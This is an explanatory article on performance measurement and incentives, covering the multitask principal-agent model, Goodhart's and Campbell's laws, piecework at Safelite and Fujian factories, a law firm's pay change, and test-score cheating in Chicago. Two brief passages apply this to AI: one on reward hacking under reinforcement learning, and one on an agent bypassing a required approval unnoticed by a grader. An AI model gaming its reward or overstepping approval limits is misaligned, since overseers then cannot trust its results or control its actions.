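# How the measurability of work shapes what people and AI systems are optimised to do

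## What makes work measurable, and what happens when a measure is rewarded

Work is measurable to the degree that someone can judge its quality from its result. A clerk can check a typed transcript against the recording in an afternoon, but a foreign policy memo has no comparable reference to check it against, and people may still argue over its merits decades later. Employers, governments and investors tend to reward the work they can measure, and economists and political scientists have long studied how this affects the work they can't. The same question now applies to AI, because developers train many AI systems by scoring their attempts at a task, and some tasks are much easier to score than others.

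A primary-school teacher's goal is for children to learn to read, calculate and reason, and to still want to learn at the end. The results are what the children can do in June that they could not do in September and, much later, how they get on at secondary school and at work. The school records only reading and mathematics test scores, attendance, and the share of the class at the expected level.

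An output metric, or metric for short, is a number that someone computes from the result of work and uses to judge that work. The end-of-year reading score is a metric, and it is also a proxy, which is a metric that stands in for a goal nobody measures directly. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a review by the economist Ann Bartel, says that a head teacher can find out whether pupils are at grade level by comparing this year's scores with last year's, but that measuring whether they came to love learning is "almost impossible".

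Public managers distinguish more levels of measurement. *The Big Questions of Public Management* (Behn, 1995) illustrates them with a health programme for pregnant women. Inputs are the clinics, the nurses and the money. Outputs are the number of women who took part and the number of visits they made. Outcomes are the number of healthy babies born to those women. Impact is the difference between that number and the number of healthy babies the same women would have had without the programme. Taxpayers want to know the impact, but nobody can observe it directly, because the same women cannot both attend the clinic and stay away. Programmes of this kind usually count babies who weigh more than 2,500 grams at birth, which is a good proxy for healthy babies because low birthweight is so closely associated with later health problems.

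### Four conditions

A job is easy to measure when people agree on what good work is, the result appears soon and is easy to check, and an outsider can tell who was responsible for it. Jobs vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

People in government often don't agree on what an agency should achieve. Behn points out that legislators may need vague or even contradictory wording to win a majority, so the agency has to choose among goals before it can measure progress. Private employers have a milder version of this problem with what Bartel's review calls "knowledge jobs", such as those of managers, lawyers, physicians and software engineers. Part of the work in these jobs is deciding what needs doing, so nobody can write down the full standard in advance.

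Delay also makes work harder to measure. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1993) gave the example of a good inner-city high school that sends few students to Princeton but many into jobs at Lockheed or the Bank of America. Those hiring decisions may come a year or two after graduation, and no routine reporting system captures them, so the school's success can't be counted when its staff are judged this year.

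Verification means checking whether finished work is good, and it takes far more effort for some kinds of work than for others. Anyone can check a payroll by recomputing it. To learn whether a manager is a good mentor, a firm has to collect and summarise the opinions of the people the manager mentored. IZA World of Labor lists the drawbacks of this kind of evaluation: it takes up senior managers' time, staff curry favour with their evaluators when they could be working, and doubts about fairness lower morale. Wilson proposed measures of policing that he thought valid, including paying a resident to count panhandlers and sleeping vagrants on a street at set times, and telephoning households before and after the police tried something new. He expected only a minority of police chiefs to want to use such measures.

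It is hard to tell how much a programme or agency contributed to an outcome that also has other causes. A rise or fall in the murder rate does not prove that the police have failed or succeeded. The share of hospital patients who recover from a disease may reflect their own habits more than their treatment. Behn gives the extreme example of a defence programme meant to deter an attack. If five years pass without an attack, one might not have happened even without the programme. Managers who face such measures tend to answer that they control their outputs but not their outcomes. Behn agrees but does not accept this as a full excuse, because no agency or firm controls everything that affects its results, and accepting it in full would mean giving up on accountability.

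Work is measurable if someone can judge its quality from the result reliably, soon and at a worthwhile cost. Measurability is a matter of degree, and a job can meet some of these conditions but not others. Birthweight is an agreed standard, is available within months and takes only a pair of scales to measure, but without a comparison group it doesn't show how much the clinic contributed.

Even an easy, accurate check may cover only the finished product and miss other parts of the job. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a paper on how researchers test AI systems, separates four kinds of outcome in organisational work: whether the output met the requirements, whether the worker handled dependencies on other people's work, whether the worker respected confidentiality and the limits of its authority, and whether the work was finished on time and within budget. If an AI agent produced the right strategic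 recommendation but bypassed a required approval, or produced it too late for colleagues to adjust, a grader who read only the recommendation would still give it full marks.

### Wilson's four types of organisation

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what staff do and whether they can observe the results. *The Promise of Performance Pay?*, by Hasnain, Manning and Pierskalla, applies this scheme to individual jobs and is the source of the examples here.

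| Type | Activity observable? | Outcome observable? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Factory assembly, rubbish collection |
| Craft | No | Yes | Tax collection, auditing, job placement |
| Procedural | Yes | No | The military |
| Coping | No | No | Policy work in the core civil service |

The type of organisation limits how a manager can manage. A rubbish-collection supervisor can follow the lorry or count the bins. The head of an audit office cannot watch auditors think, but can look at what they find. In a procedural organisation, the manager sees little besides conduct, so it is natural to enforce correct procedure. A manager of coping work can observe neither the work nor its results. In a later essay, Wilson writes that policing tends to rely instead on proxies that "almost always turn out to be process measures", such as response times and arrest rates, which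 may bear no relation to how safe a neighbourhood is.

A job's category can change when measurement improves. Hasnain and colleagues class teaching as craft work because tests now capture learning to some extent. But they also place a job with several sides in the category of its most complex side, so anyone who counts curiosity as part of teaching would have to class it as coping work. This choice affects how to read their review of performance pay in the public sector. They found that bonuses tied to explicit standards improved results in craft jobs, sometimes dramatically, and that hardly any studies covered the core civil service. Studies can report only measured outcomes, however, so better results in craft jobs don't show what happened to the rest of the work. Few of the studies followed staff for long.

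Wilson had sorted agencies by judgement. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, tried to quantify his scheme by coding more than 20,000 objectives that US federal agencies stated between 2000 and 2012. They treated an objective as observable if they could attribute its attainment directly to the agency's own programmes, and as unobservable if it depended on other actors or on social and economic conditions. An objective can therefore count as unobservable even if the agency publishes an exact figure for it every year.

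### The multitask model

Most jobs mix work that an employer can measure with work that an employer cannot. The standard economic model of such jobs comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Economic theory at the time implied that employers should tie pay closely to results, yet employment contracts very often specify a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom explained much of this mismatch by the fact that many jobs involve more than one task.

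In the version relevant here, a worker chooses how much effort, t₁ and t₂, to put into tasks 1 and 2. For a teacher, task 1 could be basic skills and task 2 higher-order thinking. Together, the two efforts are worth B to the employer and cost the worker C, both in money terms. The employer sees only a noisy signal of effort on task 1, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error. For the teacher, x could be a test score, which depends partly on luck. Pay is a base wage plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of x.

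The worker raises t₁ until one more unit of effort costs as much as the bonus it earns. Effort on task 2 earns no bonus, so the worker raises t₂ only to the point where one more unit would start to cost something. The employer foresees both choices and picks the bonus that makes the joint gain largest. That gain is the value B, minus the worker's cost C, minus a premium for the risk that luck brings into the pay packet. The base wage only divides the gain between them and drops out of the problem. As long as the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

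α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / [1 + r · σ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂)]

where

- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on task 1 and on task 2;
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which effort on each task becomes more costly as the worker does more of that task;
- C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly;
- r is the worker's aversion to risk;
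- σ₁² is the variance of the random error in the measure of task 1.

The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The numerator of the formula is therefore the gain on task 1 minus the loss on task 2. The denominator is larger, and the bonus smaller, when the measure is noisier or the worker is more risk-averse.

Numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose the worker's cost is

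C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + 0.5 · t₁ · t₂ − (t₁ + t₂)

The squared terms make each further unit of effort harder than the one before. The middle term makes effort on one task harder the more the worker has done on the other, because the worker is more tired. The last term is the satisfaction of doing the job, which is why this worker makes some effort even on a fixed wage. The usual assumption in single-task models, that nobody works without a bonus, is harmless there. It matters a good deal with two tasks, because a bonus for one can reduce the unrewarded effort that the worker puts into the other.

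With no bonus, the worker chooses efforts t₁ and t₂ so that t₁ + 0.5·t₂ = 1 and t₂ + 0.5·t₁ = 1, which gives 0.67 for each task. A bonus of 0.4 on task 1 changes the first equation to t₁ + 0.5·t₂ = 1.4 and leaves the second unchanged. Effort on task 1 rises to 1.2 and effort on task 2 falls to 0.4. Whether the employer benefits depends on how much task 2 is worth.

| Bonus on task 1 | Effort on task 1 (the metric) | Effort on task 2 | Total value if a unit of each is worth 1 | Total value if a unit of task 2 is worth 3 |
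|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 2.53 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

If a unit of task 2 is worth three times a unit of task 1, the bonus of 0.4 lowers total value from 2.67 to 2.40. The metric still rises by 80%, so the employer's own records would show a large improvement. If the two tasks are worth the same, the bonus raises value by 0.27 and the worker's cost by 0.11, so the employer and worker together are 0.16 better off before any allowance for risk.

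The formula gives the same result. In this example C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, so the numerator is B₁ − 0.5·B₂. With equal values, the best bonus is 0.5 for a measure without error and falls to 0.4 if r·σ₁² is one third. Once task 2 is worth more than twice as much as task 1, the best bonus turns negative, and the employer would gain by charging the worker for measured output. Few employers could do this, because a worker who can freely hold back measured output would do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to construct cases where the best bonus is zero even though the measure is perfectly reliable. A more accurate test of basic skills doesn't solve the problem, because the problem is what the test leaves out.

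The conclusion depends on the tasks competing. If the sign of the middle term is reversed, effort on one task makes the other easier, and the worker starts with 2 units of effort on each. The same bonus of 0.4 then raises effort on task 1 to 2.53 and on task 2 to 2.27. If drilling vocabulary makes essay writing easier to teach, for example, a bonus for vocabulary scores helps the essays too. Much of the dispute over performance pay is about the sign and size of C₁₂ in a particular job, which employers seldom know.

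At the other extreme, a worker has one total amount of effort and can divide it freely among tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with home remodelling. Builders often run late, which can be miserable for the household, yet contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The builder's attention also goes into courtesy, care over details and useful advice, none of which the contract can measure. If the builder finds an hour equally burdensome whatever the task, even a small bonus for punctuality will lead them to put every hour into finishing on time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best contract pays a fixed price even if the builder does not mind risk. Commercial construction contracts commonly do include bonuses for punctuality, which they explain by the ability of commercial buyers to specify and monitor quality. They also acknowledge that a deadline in a remodelling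 contract would be voided anyway, because homeowners keep changing the design.

Empirical evidence is consistent with the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on whether electronics firms employed their own sales staff or used independent representatives. Difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own staff. In a health care case described in Bartel's review, the US government began in 2002 to publish some of the quality measures that its inspectors recorded in nursing homes. One study found that homes improved on the published measures and deteriorated significantly on the unpublished ones, much as factory workers on output bonuses have neglected quality. It was unclear from the data whether residents were worse off overall.

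Besides paying a fixed wage, employers can get around the problem by splitting the job. They can give one worker the measurable tasks and a strong bonus, and another worker the remaining tasks and steadier pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this can be worthwhile even when the two workers are identical. Splitting the job doesn't help when the tasks cannot be separated, as when the same lesson teaches both spelling and curiosity. Employers can also restrict competing activities, which raises effort on the unmeasured task without paying for it. This is one reason a salaried bureaucrat faces tighter rules about personal business during office hours than a salesperson on commission.

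Firms can also measure more of the work. An international law firm in Bartel's review had paid its partners purely on billable hours. It cut that commission and added a bonus for training associates and other unbilled work. Partners then billed less, passed work to their teams and spent more time on the duties they had neglected, and the teams' profits rose in the short term. Adding metrics helped less at a distributor of heating and plumbing products, which gave the branches of one division sixteen equally weighted metrics. Sales and costs rose together, and profit rose only in branches with experienced managers.

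### When a measure becomes a target

A metric can track value closely for years and still be a poor thing to reward. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Risk is the noise in the measure, and distortion is the mismatch between how the worker's actions affect the measure and how they affect value. A useful measure must move with value when the worker acts, which correlation alone does not guarantee. For example, children from comfortable homes tend to score well on tests and to earn more as adults, so scores would predict earnings even if nothing teachers did to raise scores affected earnings. By contrast, a farmer's harvest is a risky basis for pay because it depends heavily on the weather, but it has little distortion because the farmer's work raises harvest and value together.

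Baker's model expresses distortion as the angle between two arrows. One arrow shows how each kind of effort changes value, and the other shows how each changes the metric. The cosine of the angle is 1 when the arrows point the same way. In the worked example, the metric responds only to task 1, so the cosine is 0.71 when the tasks are worth the same and 0.32 when task 2 is worth three times as much as task 1. Past records of the metric and of value are not enough to calculate the angle, because they mix the effects of the worker's actions with those of everything else that was going on.

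Two older maxims describe what tends to go wrong when employers and governments base decisions on a measure. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in a paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from a 1997 paper on audits of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view in the 1970s from evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Campbell's law therefore covers damage to the work itself,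 as well as the loss of information that Goodhart described.

Both maxims can hold even when nobody is dishonest. The worker in the example does more of one useful thing and less of another. Gaming is different, because it means raising a metric in ways that do not serve the goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom cover gaming in a footnote. They note that if the worker can spend effort manipulating the measure, the employer has to weigh that wasted effort against the real work a bonus induces, and the best bonus can be the same as in the model with random error. Their analysis also limits the maxims, since a target can be worth having when the unmeasured part of a job is worth little or does not compete with the measured part.

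### Reward in place of pay

Reinforcement learning is a way of training AI systems in which a score plays the role that a bonus plays in the model. A developer has the system attempt a task many times. A verifier, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, checks each attempt and returns a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. Because the reward is a metric, Baker's condition requires it to rise and fall with real quality across whatever the system might try, including attempts that no human worker would think of. Where it does not, training can produce reward hacking, the machine form of gaming. An important difference from pay is that a bonus works on a person who already has motives and keeps them when the scheme ends, whereas reinforcement learning directly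 alters the tendencies that earlier training left in the system. Those tendencies are the nearest thing an AI system has to the −(t₁ + t₂) in the worker's cost, and the original ones do not come back when the developer stops giving rewards.

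## Factory piecework and the quality it leaves uncounted

Piecework is pay for each item a worker finishes. The count is easy to keep and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure how well the worker made each item. Economists have followed workers through a switch to this kind of pay at an American car-glass repairer and at five Chinese factories, and through a partial switch away from it at a law firm.

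### Windscreen fitters at Safelite

In 1993 Safelite Auto Glass was the largest car-glass company in the United States, with about 1,000 fitters on hourly pay. Its new computer system for taking calls and scheduling jobs also let managers see how many windows each fitter installed. The average was 2.5 a day, although fitting a windscreen took less than an hour. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000), a teaching case for business students, attributes this partly to low effort. One manager complained that fitters spent too much time playing pinochle, a card game. Fitters also had trouble finding customers, and the warehouse gave them the wrong part 10 to 20% of the time.

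Safelite's managers drew up a plan to pay fitters by the piece, at about $20 for an ordinary customer's windscreen. For the first 12 weeks nobody would earn less than their old hourly wage, and after that the guaranteed minimum would drop by about 30%. Some managers expected fitters to leave, because bad weather, wrong parts and slow winters could cut fitters' pay through no fault of their own.

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), by the economist Edward Lazear, reported that output per worker rose by 44% after the switch and that profits rose too. On a base of 2.5 windows a day, that would be about 3.6. Lazear attributed about half of the gain to the average worker producing more, according to a list of his findings reprinted in *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing*, by the software vendor ShareWillow. Some of the rest came from hiring more productive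 people, and possibly from fewer resignations among the fastest fitters. A given worker's pay rose by about 10%. If their output rose by about 22%, Safelite was paying them roughly a tenth less per window.

*Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) explains why changing how a firm pays its workers also changes who works there. A firm that doesn't measure output has to pay everyone for average work, so its best workers gain by moving to a firm that does. Workers' output can differ widely. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025) reviews a study of supermarket cashiers with no performance pay, in which the gap in scanning speed between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 21%.

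In its memo to fitters about the plan, Safelite promised to keep focusing on quality. The sample pay sheet listed windows fitted, windscreens repaired and wipers sold, but not whether the glass leaked. According to IZA World of Labor, the quality of installations fell. Safelite then made fitters repair their own faulty work before taking new jobs.

This rule turns the piece rate into a reason to be careful, because an hour spent refitting a windscreen is an hour in which the fitter could have earned about $20 on a new one. Suppose that rushing a job saves s minutes and raises the chance of a defect by p. The firm traces a share d of defects to the fitter, and each repair takes R minutes. A fitter who cares only about pay gains from rushing if

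s > p · d · R

A worker might save 6 minutes on each job by rushing but have to spend 60 minutes repairing each defect the firm traces. If the firm traces every defect, rushing saves the worker time only if it spoils fewer than one extra job in ten. If the firm traces only half of the defects, that limit rises to one in five.

Safelite could trace faulty work to the fitter fairly easily, because one person fitted each window and the computer system recorded each fitter's jobs. Customers did most of the inspecting, since a driver with a leaking windscreen had good reason to phone.

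However, tracing protects only the kinds of quality that show up as defects, which a worker can be sent back to fix. *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, by Silverman and Perekoppi, compares piece-rate and hourly technicians at a large home-services firm in the energy business. The piece-rate technicians finished jobs faster and had similar defect rates, but they scored lower on customer satisfaction.

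### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Defects are much harder to trace if nobody records who made what. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment under those conditions, run between 2009 and 2012 at five electronics and clock factories in Fujian province. The 126 workers did simple jobs on their own, such as packing wall clocks or wedging parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but checked at most 5% of the items for quality, and they kept no record of who had made the ones they checked.

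After a baseline round, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. In the next round, usually a day later, the two groups swapped. At one clock factory, where the average had been about 600 pieces an hour, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each piece beyond 700. Bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay.

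The workers did not know they were in an experiment, or that the researchers had hired inspectors to check everything they made. The inspectors worked out of sight or while the workers were off duty, and they counted every mistake. At the alarm factory, for example, a worker could make a mistake when plugging a circuit into a shell, sticking on a label, brushing some of the parts, folding the instructions or packing everything in a box. The defect rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number the worker could have made.

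Output was 16.2% higher under the bonus than under the thank-you letter. Hong and colleagues put the increase in the defect rate at 72.4%, but the plain averages show a smaller increase of about a third, from 1.2% with the letter to 1.6% with the bonus. That difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The 72.4% figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny constant to every record before taking logs. They say that the size of the constant makes no difference to the result.

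The thank-you letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline. It did not raise the defect rate in a regression comparing workers with their own earlier records, so these workers could speed up at least a little without making more mistakes.

Nearly all of the effect of the bonus came from workers whose everyday pay was a flat hourly wage.

| | Flat hourly base pay (64 workers) | Piece-rate base pay (62 workers) |
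|---|---|---|
| Extra output, bonus compared with letter | 29.0% | 3.7% |
| Average defect rate, baseline | 1.90% | 0.13% |
| Average defect rate, letter | 2.37% | 0.12% |
| Average defect rate, bonus | 3.16% | 0.13% |

In the journal version of the study, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report that quality fell significantly, in the statistical sense, only among workers on flat pay. They speculate that piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit, so another bonus could not change much. If so, the result does not show that piece rates leave quality unharmed. In the multitask model, workers on a permanent piece rate have already moved effort from quality to quantity, and in these factories they would have done so long before the study began.

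The piece-rate workers' very low defect rate seems to suggest the opposite, but it may simply be hard to make mistakes when wedging parts into a clock module. Workers on different kinds of pay did different jobs in different factories, and the factories' pay schemes were not assigned at random.

Even for the workers on flat pay, the bonus may have been worth having. Assuming at most one defect per item, about 2.4 of every 100 items these workers made after the thank-you letter were faulty. With the bonus, they made 129 items in the same time, and about 4.1 were faulty. The factory gained 27 good items and fewer than two bad ones, so it lost money only if a bad item cost it more than about sixteen good ones brought in. A burglar alarm that fails might well cost that much. This calculation leaves out the cost of the bonus, which the researchers set high enough to make sure workers would respond.

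Most earlier experiments had found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this is because the workers knew that someone could see the quality of their work. Two of the researchers had earlier tested a quantity bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and quality did not suffer.

In one experiment, the *Journal of Public Economics* paid its referees to send in reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before. But their anonymous reports to the papers' authors got slightly shorter.

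Workers' beliefs about inspection may matter as much as the inspection itself. *Piece Rates and Multitasking* (Klein, 2015) describes an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, who argue that workers can take a piece rate as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring. Under certain conditions, this belief can outweigh the temptation to cut corners. The Fujian workers already knew how lightly their factories inspected these jobs, so a bonus was unlikely to convince them that they were closely monitored.

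### Billable hours at a law firm

Billed hours, like fitted windscreens, are easy to count and closely tied to revenue. In *Incentives for Lawyers*, Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw (2017) studied the international law firm, mentioned earlier, that had paid its partners on billable hours. Until June 2007, the lawyers who led its teams received 30 to 50% of what clients paid for the hours they billed. This suited a young firm that needed clients. As the firm grew, it also needed these leaders to train the junior lawyers on their teams, known as associates, and to help run the firm. Management struggled to get the leaders to take an active part in meetings. The commission also gave them a reason to keep work that an associate could have done.

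From June 2007 the firm cut the commission to 15%, raised salaries and introduced a leadership bonus. Training and managing associates counted for 20% of the bonus, and helping to run the firm for 15%. The rest depended on what the leader did for the firm's reputation and its commercial and financial results. Evaluators based the scores on both figures and their own judgement. Leaders' total pay did not change significantly, but salary rose from about 6% to 29% of it.

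Bartel and colleagues used monthly records of 131 leaders and 369 associates from 2005 to 2010. Under the new scheme, leaders spent seven more hours a month on unbilled work, an increase of a third. They billed 7.6 fewer hours, though this fall is only weakly significant. Each associate billed about nine more hours. An average team had two associates, so the firm gained about 18 billable hours from them and lost fewer than eight from the leader. Revenue per billed hour did not change, and the associates' extra revenue exceeded their extra pay. The old commission was meant to maximise billing, but it seems to have kept the team's total billing lower.

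The evidence for this is weaker than a controlled experiment's because the firm changed everyone's pay at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. A recession also fell in the later period, though the researchers adjusted for it. They attribute the shift to the pay scheme because the firm made no other organisational changes at the time. They could not estimate the effect on long-run profit, which was the firm's reason for changing the scheme.

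They also couldn't tell how well the leaders used their unbilled time. Unbilled hours are an input, and the records look the same whether a leader spends an hour teaching an associate or courting the people who score the bonus. Physicians in Quebec who moved from fees for each service to a mix of daily pay and smaller fees provided fewer billable services and spent longer on each. IZA World of Labor counts the extra time as better care, which is plausible, but here too, time doesn't measure results, in this case how patients fared.

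### Who pays for a defect

The Safelite fitters and the Fujian workers all had a reason to rush. Hong and colleagues point out that a Safelite fitter who installed a windscreen badly had to replace it at his own cost. But if a badly packed alarm was returned at all, it went to the factory, where nobody could tell who had packed it.

The factories could have copied part of Safelite's remedy by recording who made each item, as the inspectors in the experiment did. But they would also have had to find the defects, and they checked at most one item in twenty, so d in the formula above is at most 0.05. If rushing still saves 6 minutes and a repair takes 60, a worker would gain by rushing even if it spoiled every job. To deter rushing as strongly as full inspection would, a factory would have to charge the worker 20 hours' pay for each defect it found. A worker whose faulty item happened to be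 sampled could then lose more than two days' pay over one mistake. Hong and colleagues make a milder recommendation, that an employer who can't pay for quality should at least try to observe it and perhaps publish the results.

In other work, employers can't hold anyone responsible for a defect because it takes too long to appear or has too many possible causes. Lazear and Shaw contrast hedge-fund traders, whose gains and losses are easy to count and show up fairly soon, with lenders at commercial banks, whose loans take years to mature. Banks therefore tend to pay lenders for inputs such as hours at the loan desk. The law firm had a similar problem with training. A poorly taught associate may not make a serious mistake for years, and by then several leaders may have taught that associate, so the firm could only reward leaders for the effort they put into teaching.

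Hoffman and Stanton report evidence that workers respond to performance pay in teaching, medicine and law, as well as in routine work. They caution that the studies of individual productivity come from settings where output can be credited to one person. Employers in those settings also have the best chance of tracing a defect, so the published evidence may make piecework look safer for quality than it would be in most jobs.

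## School test scores as a measure of teaching

Poor teaching can take years to show. A child who never understood fractions may not struggle until algebra, three teachers later. To get an earlier result, many school systems use standardised tests, in which all pupils answer the same questions and are marked by the same rules. In the United States, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test elementary pupils every year, rate schools by the results and step in where progress was too slow. Two decades later, *Policy Dialogue* (2022) described judging schools by tests as a core feature of American education on which there was still no consensus.

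A test can cover only a fraction of the skills in a subject. Suppose a mathematics course teaches 100 skills, the test covers 20 of them, and a class has mastered 50 of the 100, including 10 of the 20 on the test. If the teacher can't tell which 20 will come up, teaching ten more skills raises both mastery of the course and the expected score from 50% to 60%. If the same 20 come up every year, the teacher can teach the ten that the class hasn't mastered. Mastery still rises to 60%, but the score rises to 100% and no longer shows how well the pupils know the rest of the course.

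Schools also have goals that reading and mathematics tests do not cover, such as teaching science and history and keeping pupils enrolled until they finish.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Chicago's public schools had long given the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics, mainly to show teachers and parents how each child was doing. In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that stayed on probation could lose all its staff. Soon afterwards, pupils in grades three, six and eight also had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a grade.

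Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had changed or supplied pupils' answers. They searched for two signs of cheating in pupils' answers to every question, using data for grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000.

One sign was a large gain in scores followed by a very small gain, or a fall, the next year, when the same pupils had other teachers. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes in the same grade, subject and year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

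SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets 0.95² + 0.9², or 1.71 out of a possible 2. A class at the 50th percentile both years gets 0.5.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for blocks of identical answers that were unlikely to arise by chance, unusual similarity across the whole test, similarity concentrated on a few questions, and pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right. In one suspect class, many pupils gave the same answers to a run of questions in the middle of the test.

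Suspicious answers and suspicious score changes can each have an innocent cause, and in most classes the two were almost unrelated. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with suspicious score changes rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating and estimated that it occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classes each year. The true figure is probably higher, because when they altered six answers for half the pupils in real classes' records, their method caught the change less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who had raised scores by as much.

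In spring 2002 the school system let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows the average gain, in test points, from spring 2001 to each of the two 2002 tests.

| Classes | Reading, ordinary test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, ordinary test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
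| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

Classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of their gains, so their teachers seem to have been unusually good. Classes with suspicious answers but no large gains had made about half of a normal year's progress, which the altered answers had hidden.

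Teachers also cheated more when they had stronger incentives. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the rate of detected cheating by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, against an average rate of 1.1% on any one test. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. The threat of losing staff was enough to have an effect, since no elementary school on probation had actually lost its staff in those years. Opportunity mattered too, as teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Jacob and Levitt point out that ordinary safeguards, like those for American college admission tests, could prevent most of this kind of cheating at fairly low cost.

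### Pupils near the pass mark

In an earlier version of their paper, Jacob and Levitt found that teachers cheated most for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally. A few extra correct answers could lift these pupils over the reading norm used to decide whether a school went on probation. Honest teachers have a similar reason to concentrate on them. If the pass mark is 60 and extra help adds five points, giving that help to a pupil on 57 improves the school's rating, while giving it to one on 30 or 80 has no effect.

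In *Left Behind By Design* (2007), Neal and Schanzenbach studied Chicago fifth graders after No Child Left Behind took effect and sixth graders after the 1996 reform. Scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest fifth graders did no better in reading or mathematics than before, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the pass mark determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

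Ballou and Springer (2009) tested the same idea with more than two million records from seven states. In the early years of No Child Left Behind, tests in only some grades counted towards a school's rating, which let the researchers compare pupils' results in years when their tests counted and years when they didn't. They too found a trade-off between pupils near the pass mark and the rest, but the effect on any one pupil was not large.

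A different scoring rule would remove much of this incentive. C-SAIL, a research centre on school standards, recommends replacing the single pass mark with as many performance levels as possible and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their current level. Progress by a pupil scoring 30 would then count too.

### Subjects and skills outside the test

Teachers can also move time between subjects. In his 2005 academic paper on Chicago, Brian Jacob reported that teachers had shifted away from science and social studies, where little depended on the scores. In *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, he describes a similar pattern within mathematics. The share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. The Iowa test gives a lot of weight to number concepts and computation, which may also be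 easier to teach.

Teachers who work longer hours can spend more time on one subject without taking it from another. According to Columbia Business School, economists using national samples found that pressure from No Child Left Behind led untenured teachers in tested grades to work longer hours. The pressure had neutral or positive effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their progress in reading, mathematics and science, as measured by tests with no stakes attached. In the multitask model's terms, these teachers raised their total effort, and their unrewarded work did not get worse on average.

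### Checking a rewarded test against an unrewarded one

If pupils have learned more of a subject, they should also do better on another test of it. Researchers therefore often compare scores on the test that carries rewards with scores on one that doesn't.

By 2000, Chicago's scores on the Iowa test were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in mathematics, and 0.2 higher in reading, than Jacob predicted from earlier trends and changes in the pupil population. The mathematics gain equalled about a quarter of a year's progress. Other Midwestern cities showed no such rise. Cheating was far too rare to explain Chicago's gains. If 2% of classes cheated on a given test and each gained a full year's progress, the city average would rise by only a fiftieth of a year. More pupils were answering every question, but guessing accounted for only a small part of the gains.

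Chicago pupils also took an Illinois state test that had no consequences for them or their schools. Their scores on it had begun to improve relative to other Illinois cities before the reform, and in grades three and six they improved no faster afterwards. On this evidence, the reform did little for learning outside the Iowa test. Jacob is more cautious, because the state test put more weight on problem-solving and allowed several correct answers to a question, and because pupils may have stopped trying on a test that no longer mattered.

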